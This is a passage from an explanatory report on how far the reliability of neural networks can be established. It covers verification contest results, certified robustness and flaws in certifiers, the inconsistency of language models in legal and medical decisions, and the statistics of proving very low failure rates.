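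The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its stability is to prove. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allowed changes to only a few pixels, but failed on 77 of 200 problems for transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers are the design behind today's language models, but those in the contest had only two or three layers, classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and were tested with changes of just 1/255. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed these problems after removing images for which it had found an adversarial example or an easy proof.

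Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer properties hold. Nobody can tell from this contest whether it was right, because only a counterexample would expose an error, and a strong search had already found none for these images. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problem sets.

The Lipschitz approach is hard to apply to transformers for a different reason. Attention, their central operation, multiplies parts of the input by one another. The simplest such function is x², which changes by 0.21 when x goes from 1 to 1.1 but by about 20 when x goes from 100 to 100.1. Because the change produced by a step of the same size can grow without limit, attention has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

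### How much accuracy a proof costs

Konstantin Kaulen contributed six image classifiers to the contest, all trained specifically to make their stability provable. Ladner and colleagues describe these classifiers as state of the art. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time.

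| Task and budget (maximum norm) | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
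| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is less than half of the 75% that the best adversarially trained network keeps under attack. The main reason is that training the standard network to have provable decisions greatly reduced its accuracy, leaving it less accurate and less stable than the adversarially trained one. A better verifier would help little, because even if every unsettled image turned out to be stable, the standard network's robust accuracy at that budget would be at most 36.83% (35.49% certified plus 1.34% unsettled). At 2/255, however, the wide network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to almost 75%, so a better verifier might raise its certified accuracy considerably.

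In the contest, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 harder problems drawn from these six networks, and no other tool settled more than 33. The set deliberately included images on which verification had run out the 1,000-second limit.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, the field's best-known success, uses 45 small networks to advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The contest checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Early verification tools took up to several days on some of these problems and never finished others. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

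The small number of inputs helps because a verifier can divide the input space into boxes and check each one. Cutting each of five input ranges into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check. Doing the same for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would give 10³⁰⁷² boxes, which is too many to check.

An engineer can also write a specification, for example that the network must not advise "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. A proof that the network meets this specification covers every such state, including those never tested, and shows that the advice is right in that respect as well as stable. Nobody can write a comparable rule for which images, each a list of 150,528 numbers, show a pedestrian, so developers usually prove only that the decision stays the same for images close to a particular photograph.

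Other control and engineering tasks share these advantages. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems about whether a network can keep a simulated drone stable, and all 62 about networks that predict how long aircraft parts will last. Some of those 62 were about whether the prediction stays within a given range when the sensor readings are within another.

A tool settles a property by either proving it or finding a counterexample. The tools found counterexamples to 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu properties. In the contest's second part, they refuted all 50 properties in a new monotonicity set, which typically require an output never to fall as an input rises. Developers can respond to these results by repairing the network or restricting its use. A network that satisfied all ten original properties could still give bad advice in situations they don't describe, and the proofs assume that the sensors report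 the aircraft's state correctly.

### What a certificate does not cover

As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy counts only correct decisions, but researchers can calculate it only for test images with known labels, not for a hospital's new scans.

The hospital's choice of method also determines what it can prove about new patients. A Lipschitz network can give a radius for every new scan as it arrives, and the hospital could send scans with a small radius to a doctor. Solver-based checks are usually too slow for this. When they are run around individual images, they provide evidence about a test set, and the hospital has to assume that the test set resembles its own patients.

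A certificate also holds only for a specific norm and radius. The smoothed classifier with a radius of 1.16 is safe from an attacker who changes one value of a photograph from 0 to 1, since that change has a 2-norm of 1. But changing all 150,528 values by one brightness step gives a 2-norm of about 1.5, which is outside the guarantee. Moving the photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a far larger 2-norm, although people would see no difference.

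Researchers can certify more realistic changes if they can describe them mathematically. One contest set concerns networks that recognise indoor objects while a camera moves. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the set's 100 properties and refuted six, but the camera typically moves only a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Ordinary vibration would move a robot's camera more than that.

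The proofs also assume that the network's weights don't change, but radiation or a deliberate attack on a computer's memory can change them. Wurm proved that checking a network whose weights may vary within small ranges is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems. This is true even of networks without ReLUs or any other non-linear steps, although those networks are easy to check when their weights are fixed.

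### When the certifier is wrong

A theorem about Lipschitz constants applies to exact numbers, but the program that calculates the certificate can contain mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws in the published certifier for GloRo, a method for training Lipschitz networks.

The most dramatic error was in the code that calculated the Lipschitz constants. The team trained a digit classifier with no special protection, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. These changes offset each other and hardly affect the network's true Lipschitz constants, but the certifier computed tiny ones. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. The team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified digits,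 out of 10,000 in the test set, so the true figure could be no higher than about 13%.

Because of another programming error, the certifier certified an input as stable at any radius if all its class scores were equal. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its decision has no stability. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that gives every class a score of zero, and the team found such inputs for three kinds of image.

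Only the third flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. In networks with very small weights, rounding could turn a Lipschitz constant into zero. Because the radius is the margin divided by that constant, the certifier would then accept almost any radius.

Tobler and colleagues also criticise power iteration, a common way of estimating how much a layer can stretch its input. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and overstates the radius. Underestimating each of eight layers by 1% would make the radius about 8% too large.

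The team wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check whether a program meets its written specification. The replacement calculates with exact fractions and uses bounds that never underestimate the constant. It works only on simple ReLU networks without convolutions, and the team's verification doesn't cover some floating-point problems. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which uses low-precision arithmetic to keep training practical, so its guarantee depends on how numbers are rounded throughout the process.

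Solver-based tools make mistakes as well. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug, and NeuralSAT gave 94. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a problem set in which the designers had hidden hard-to-find counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, gave none and came second.

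Rounding can make it unclear which answer is right. If an input lies almost exactly on the decision boundary, two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can reach different decisions. The organisers therefore check every counterexample with one fixed version of the software and don't penalise a tool whose counterexample misses by less than 0.0001. They hope eventually to require any tool that claims no counterexample exists to supply a written proof that a separate program can check.

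## Inconsistent decisions by language models in law, medicine and agent work

A certificate covers every input within a stated distance of the original, but no simple distance shows whether two texts mean the same thing. Adding "not" to a patient's message changes one word and can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Researchers therefore test language models, the networks behind chatbots, mainly for consistency. In place of a small perturbation, they use changes that shouldn't affect the decision:

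- rewording the question or the instructions that come with it
- reordering the material, such as the options in a multiple-choice question
- adding typing errors, extra spaces or capital letters
- adding irrelevant detail or other questions to the same request
- changing nothing and running the same prompt (the text given to the model) again

A program can check that a perturbation stays within 8/255, but a person has to judge whether a reworded prompt has kept its meaning. Repeating a prompt requires no such judgment because the input is identical.

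### The same legal question twenty times

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

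*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading models of late 2024 on 500 cases in which a panel of three US appeal judges had split two to one. Another model summarised the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that the tested models would not recognise the case. Each tested model answered each question 20 times at temperature 0.

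| Model | Questions on which the 20 answers differed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A question counts as inconsistent if even one of its 20 answers deviates, and GPT-4o and Gemini gave only one or a few deviating answers to many questions. Two lawyers who each asked once would therefore get conflicting answers less often than the table may suggest. But they would have trouble noticing that anything was wrong. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the model had weighed the arguments.

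Judges disagreed on these open questions, so neither answer is plainly an error. Courts still don't let judges settle them by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench after he decided a child custody case by tossing a coin.

### Why answers differ at temperature 0

The cause is rounding, which can also make two verification programs disagree when they add the same numbers in a different order. For example, a program that calculates 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ from left to right gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it gets 0.1 if it calculates 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1.

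Such differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the two runs continued with different words. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so a model that reasons at length can reach a different conclusion.

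Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to parallel calculations on the chip. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this for the usual calculations in a language model. When the company repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last bit. It found that the cause was batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The software splits up the additions differently depending on how many requests there are, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

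To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

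Yuan and colleagues reduce the rounding errors instead. They ran four small models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the model's accuracy on these problems did not vary, though small differences remained on other tests.

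Many differences in wording are harmless. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that small models almost never repeated an answer word for word, but their answers scored between 0.94 and 0.97 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. Even if a model's answers are made repeatable on one machine, a software update may change them. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026), models gave matching answers on only 45% to 75% of questions when run under two versions of CUDA, the software that runs calculations on Nvidia's chips.

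Neither fix makes a close decision less arbitrary. A repeatable system always decides a close case the same way when given the same text, but the decision may change if a patient adds a comma.

### Rewording a patient's message

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 208 patient messages in nine ways that should not have affected the medical advice. They asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Answers vary between runs even when the message is unchanged, so they subtracted that variation. The table gives the remaining effect on advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

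| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice | Extra cases wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| More expressive language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| More hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Capital letters | 5.4 | 2.9 |

A language model made the first three changes and may have altered something medically relevant, since a patient who sounds unsure about a symptom gives weaker evidence of it. A simple program inserted the spaces and capitals, so those changes don't have this problem. Capitals also lowered diagnostic accuracy by 7 to 8 points on a separate set of 1,333 exam-style cases. After the program added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

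*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), led by two of the same researchers, made a larger comparison with physicians. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience judged cases in original and altered forms, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original version. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the patient's language became more expressive.

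The team then kept only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, to exclude changes that might have altered the medical facts. The physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points between the original and altered versions, while the five models lost between 1.3 points (MedGemma) and 14.2 (a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1). GPT-4o lost 3.6. This selection favours the physicians, because it removes cases where their majority answer changed. There were still many cases in which the models changed their advice and most doctors did not.

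All five models date from 2024 and 2025. MedGemma was among the least accurate on the original cases but the least affected by rewording, so a hospital that chose by accuracy alone would not have picked the most consistent model.

### Whether consistency has kept pace with accuracy

The answer depends on the task, and the clearest evidence of a lag comes from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times. The measure is

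outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure, which keeps consistency apart from accuracy. An agent whose success on every task was a coin toss would average 0.2.

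Two agents that are both 60% accurate can differ greatly in consistency. One might always solve the same 60 tasks out of 100, so its users can learn which tasks to give it. The other might have a 60% chance of solving each task, so over five runs it would solve almost every task at least once, but only about 8% of them every time.

Consistency was modest for all 15 models. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates rose only slightly. That score improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the research tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but some failed when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions.

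On a narrower task, extracting data from clinical records, *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that larger models tended to be both more accurate and more consistent under rewording. Questions with one definite answer show the same pattern. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 (2025) scored between 98.6% and 98.8% under three quite different sets of instructions, and shuffling the answer options changed whether its answer was correct on only five questions. But Ku reworded only the instructions, so the result is weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would handle a patient's phrasing.

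Newer models can be very consistent on tasks they nearly always get right. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 every time. As with retrained classifiers, near-perfect accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency, but at lower accuracy, the score from one run can hide a large gap between the number of problems a model solves at least once and the number it solves every time.

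The same study shows how hard it is for a customer to tell why a model's results have changed. About a day after the first test, Claude Opus 5's score on impossible versions of the problems fell by more than the spread of its three earlier runs, although the prompts and the reported model name were the same. The researchers could not tell whether the company had altered the model or whether its answers varied more than the three runs had shown.

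*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that language models' judgements about contracts were still sensitive in September 2026 to other content in the request, even when the question and its possible answers stayed the same. Claude Haiku changed 15 of 90 judgements when that content changed, 12 of them from right to wrong. Each model made each of 30 judgements twelve times under varying conditions, and Claude Sonnet was right every time on 23 of them.

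*To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) found greater consistency when it repeated identical items to five models that return a choice together with its probability. Given the same 50 items twice, four models made the same choice every time and the fifth did so for 96% of items. With so few items, a model that never changed its choice could still have a true rate of change of nearly 6%. The test also didn't vary the wording, so it doesn't show whether rephrasing an item would change a model's choice.

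### Judges and doctors as a baseline

A fair comparison also has to measure how much people disagree. If a panel of judges splits two to one, two of its members picked at random agree 33% of the time. A model that favours one party in 14 of 20 runs gives the same answer in two random runs 58% of the time. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme selected these cases because the judges had split, and appeal panels often agree.

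*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compares people's answers to legal questions with those of models. A typical person's answers were 21 to 23 points from the average of all the people. Claude Opus 4.1's answers were about as far from that average (22.9 points), and GPT-4.1's were slightly closer (19.7). The article also cites evidence that irrelevant events sway judges. A 2011 study of parole hearings found that favourable rulings became rarer during a session and more common again after meal breaks, though a reply in the same journal argued that the analysis had overlooked other factors. A 2018 study found that juveniles in Louisiana received longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

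*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared how 36 medical students and four models answered the same three questions about home care, visits and tests. On Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the students scored only 0.2 to 0.4, and the models averaged about 0.12 higher. The models were also unanimous about 14 percentage points more often than the students. The difference in unanimity may be partly because the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral.

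The students were less affected than the models by changes of gender and style. They were more affected when a language model had rewritten the case as a summary, and then recommended over 30% more often that patients manage at home. The summaries may have omitted or understated symptoms. No student saw two versions of a case, so these differences also include disagreement between students. A single experienced doctor might be more consistent.

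Given this evidence, a fair amount of random variation is acceptable. If two doctors would often disagree about a patient, that two runs of a model sometimes disagree is a poor reason to reject it, especially if it is right as often as they are. The response to wording is harder to justify on these grounds, because doctors and students were both less sensitive to a patient's tone. It also has different consequences in a model. A patient whose doctor takes expressive patients less seriously may do better with another doctor, but if every clinic in a region uses the same model, a patient who asks for a second opinion will send it the same kind of message and is likely to get the same wrong advice.

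### Voting and abstaining

A common remedy for random variation is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. Suppose that a patient needs to see a doctor. If the patient writes plainly, the model says so in 80% of runs. If the patient writes expressively about the same symptoms, it says so in only 30%. If the runs are independent, voting has the following effect:

| Runs per decision | Plain message: right answer | Expressive message: right answer | Two plain messages get different answers | A plain and an expressive message get different answers |
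|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 32% | 62% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 11% | 80% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 97% |

Voting almost removes the disagreement between patients who write the same way. It also makes the model almost certain to treat the expressive patient differently, because a majority vote amplifies the model's most common answer to each text. If expressive wording had lowered the share of right answers only to 60%, a majority vote over five runs would have raised it to 68%. Voting helps as long as the right answer remains the most common one under every wording. The physicians' comparison supports this, since each model answer in *Sense and Sensitivity* was already the majority of three runs.

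Voting can work well against random errors. In Ku's test, GPT-5's first answers were right 97.3% of the time, and the majority answer of five was right 99.0% of the time. Voting corrected 18 of about 28 errors and introduced none. Ku considers the gain negligible, but removing almost two-thirds of the errors is a considerable improvement for high-stakes use. On most of the ten or so questions that voting still got wrong, GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer all five times.

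A hospital or court could instead pass a case to a person whenever the model's runs disagree. GPT-5's five answers were unanimous on 92.8% of the questions, so a person would have had to review about 75 of the 1,037. Those 75 include all 18 errors that voting corrected, but no one would review the unanimous errors. Running the model on the original question and several rewordings would catch some of them. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* recommends measuring how often rewording changes the answers before each release, and sending unstable prompts for review.

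The model's own confidence is another possible signal for abstaining. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the success rate, so that the model succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to abstain on. That choice depends on discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that calibration had improved noticeably by mid-2026. Discrimination had generally improved in customer service, but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

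Developers can also leave less of the decision to the model. *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of medical triage, ran several systems ten times on each of 50 scenarios. A model that searched the web changed its answer at least once on 13 scenarios. A system that carried out a medical guideline step by step was right in all ten runs on 47. When the model read the whole guideline before deciding, its answers were almost as consistent, but it was right in all ten runs on only 43 scenarios and wrong in all ten on one. Following explicit steps therefore mainly improved correctness, while having the guideline in either form went with more consistent answers. The method needs a guideline that covers the case, and the judges in a two-to-one decision did not have one.

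## How much evidence a high-stakes reliability claim needs

Developers can measure a failure rate by counting errors if errors are common enough to appear in a test. A medical model that gives wrong advice in 5% of cases will do so about 50 times in a test of 1,000 cases. But a flight-control computer has to fail so rarely that any affordable test will probably contain no failures, and the developer has to work out what that result proves about the failure rate.

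### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent of one another. The probability of N uses without a failure is (1 − p)^N. By the usual 95% standard, a test without failures rules out every value of p for which that result would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is the p that solves

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, or N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

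For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/N.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report operations without complications (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). After 300 operations without a complication, a surgeon can claim only that the complication rate is probably below 1%.

A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below p therefore needs about 3/p uses without a failure.

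| Claim | Test needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Less than one wrong decision per 1,000 scans | 3,000 scans |
| Fewer deaths per mile than US traffic in 2013 (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles |
| Less than one failure per million hours | 3 million hours, or about 340 years |
| Less than one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The last requirement comes from civil aviation, where it applies to failures that could destroy an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it is not excessive. At the required failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Running 1,000 copies of the system at once would shorten the test from 340,000 years to 340.

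A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N. A system that only just meets its target, with a true failure rate of 3/N, has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. If its true rate is a tenth of that, the chance is 74%. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer needs a system much better than the target requires.

### How many miles a driverless car would need

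In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars. They imagined a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. The fleet would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, and it would have to do so without a fatal crash.

Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer. Suppose their true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 11.3 billion miles, we would expect about 124 deaths with human drivers and about 99 with the cars. Chance typically moves a count of 99 up or down by its square root, about 10, so the gap of 25 is two and a half times the typical variation. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this distance gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 95% standard. The 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive that far. If the cars were only 5% safer, the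 required distance would be 215 billion miles.

Less serious events need far less driving because they are more common.

| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries and crashes are therefore the practical measure, but an imperfect substitute for deaths. A self-driving car could avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed. The figures for human drivers are also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. The US death rate also fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so self-driving cars that match today's drivers may not match drivers ten years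 from now.

The number of years in these estimates depends on fleet size. A company with 2,500 cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in six months, but would still need about 20 years to cover 11 billion. Those cars would also be carrying passengers or sharing roads with people who had not agreed to take part in a test, so a larger fleet doesn't change Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about proving safety before release.

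### Why testing cannot reach the highest levels

Two papers published in 1993 made the general case long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli first explain what a failure rate means for software. A program doesn't wear out, and on a given input it is either right or wrong, so it has a failure rate only because its inputs are unpredictable. The same is true of a neural network with fixed weights, so their arguments apply to it too.

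Developers can extrapolate from the improvement in reliability as they find and correct faults, but that improvement slows as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with records from a command and control system. When the testers had seen 40 failures, they had run the system for 6,380 units of time and could expect 289 more before the next failure. After 130 failures, they had run it for 74,364 units and could expect 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the expected wait less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

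Butler and Finelli extrapolated the same kind of trend for a small program that had failed on 0.08% of inputs after six corrections. The developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last fault alone would take hundreds of thousands of years at ten inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a test should lead someone to believe. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, then

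probability that it runs for a further time t without failing = t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of lasting another ten hours but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can conclude more, but a strong enough reason is hard to find. Suppose a company has used the same development method for ten earlier products, and all of them met their targets. With no other information, the probability that the next one will is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, which is far below the certainty that an aircraft needs. A bridge builder can add a safety margin by designing for twice the expected load, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable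 measure of stress. It fails because of unusual combinations of inputs, not too much of any one thing. Adversarial examples fit this description, since a network that withstands heavy noise may fail on a small change chosen to cause an error.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier argument but denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but more computing power doesn't remove doubts about whether the simulator is realistic or whether the program that checks the results is correct.

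Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Measurement is more feasible for systems that rarely make decisions, because under Butler and Finelli's formula the required testing time falls in proportion to the number of decisions, provided each test is quick. At a tenth of a second per test, proving that a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over ten hours of use takes over a million years if it makes ten decisions a second, but only 1.3 years if it makes one a day.

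This matters for medicine, where a network may assess each patient only once. A computer that reads ten scans a second could process 3 million stored scans in three and a half days, enough to support a claim of one error in a million. But each scan also needs a correct diagnosis to compare against, and the error rate of those diagnoses must be well below one in a million. No panel of radiologists is nearly that accurate, so errors in the diagnoses would limit the claim before computing speed did.

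### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three applies to independent tests of a fixed system under fixed conditions. In an exchange quoted by Ladkin in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Phil Koopman calls the 2016 mileage calculation dated because researchers have since explored many ways it can mislead about whether a car is acceptably safe.

Tests count towards N only if they are independent. A camera may take ten pictures a second, but neighbouring pictures are almost the same. If the network fails to recognise a parked lorry in one picture, it will probably fail in the next fifty. A developer who counts every picture as a test will therefore claim a failure rate that is much too low.

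The evidence has to be gathered in the same conditions as later use. Suppose a network makes 3 million decisions without a failure, 1% of them in snow. The limit on its overall failure rate is one in a million, but it could still fail on one in 10,000 decisions in snow, because so few of its decisions are made there. If the same network is then used in a city where 30% of decisions are made in snow, its overall failure rate could be 30 in a million, thirty times the original limit. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

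Updating the system also invalidates the calculation. A correction may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the corrected program for a long time. Programmers can limit a change in conventional software to a few lines, but retraining a network can change every weight. Copies of a network that differ only in their random seed can behave differently under unusual conditions despite equal test scores. A company that retrains its network every month and treats each version as new would need to drive 275 million miles a month to support the claim about deaths. It can avoid this only with a separate argument that the new version is no worse than the old one.

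The calculation is least reliable when someone attacks the network. Suppose inputs that fool a network make up one in a trillion of those it normally meets. The network could run for centuries without a failure, but someone who finds one such input can submit it repeatedly and make the network fail every time. If a tester tries 3,000 attacks and none works, the rule of three limits the success rate of attacks drawn from the same source to one in a thousand, but a real attacker will look for a different source. The Go program that beat every attacker it had trained against still lost many games to a new one. A claim about resistance to attack needs either a proof or a limit on what attackers can reach, such as file protection.

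### Building an estimate from small regions

The cell-by-cell method of Zhao and colleagues gets more from the same data by testing the surroundings of each input as well. It has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. The smallest distance between known examples of different classes sets the size.
2. Estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
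3. Find each cell's right answer from the labelled examples in it, then measure how often the network is wrong on random points from the cell.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use and add up the results.

They demonstrated this on points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The cells' average error rate was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by use raised the average to 0.49%, because the network made most of its mistakes near the middle, where most of the points lay.

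Yet the same network was wrong on 1.8% of its test points, nearly four times the estimate. One likely reason is that the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct in cells with no data, so it records no error if the network is wrong throughout such a cell. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong where the network has regions of very poor performance, which are also the regions that matter most in high-stakes use.

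Photographs have far too many cells to check. For CIFAR-10, the team compressed the images to 16 numbers each, divided up that smaller space, and tested only the 23,000 cells with the most use. The results show how much the weighting can matter:

| Data | Error on the test set | Average error across cells | Error weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
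| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The image figures do not predict failures in use. The distance between classes determines how far the test points may lie from real images, but it is unrelated to how much a camera's pictures vary. The method also assumes that all points in a small region are equally likely, which is seldom true of real disturbances. Zhao and colleagues list both the true distribution of inputs and the natural variation around each input as unsolved problems.

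*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method and applied it to adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error on the test set from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the error rate estimated from the regions around the images. As with random noise, which network is more reliable then depends on how much real inputs differ from the test images.

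None of these estimates is close to one failure in a million, let alone one in a billion. The method is more useful for showing a developer which assumptions a reliability claim depends on and where further testing would reduce the uncertainty most.

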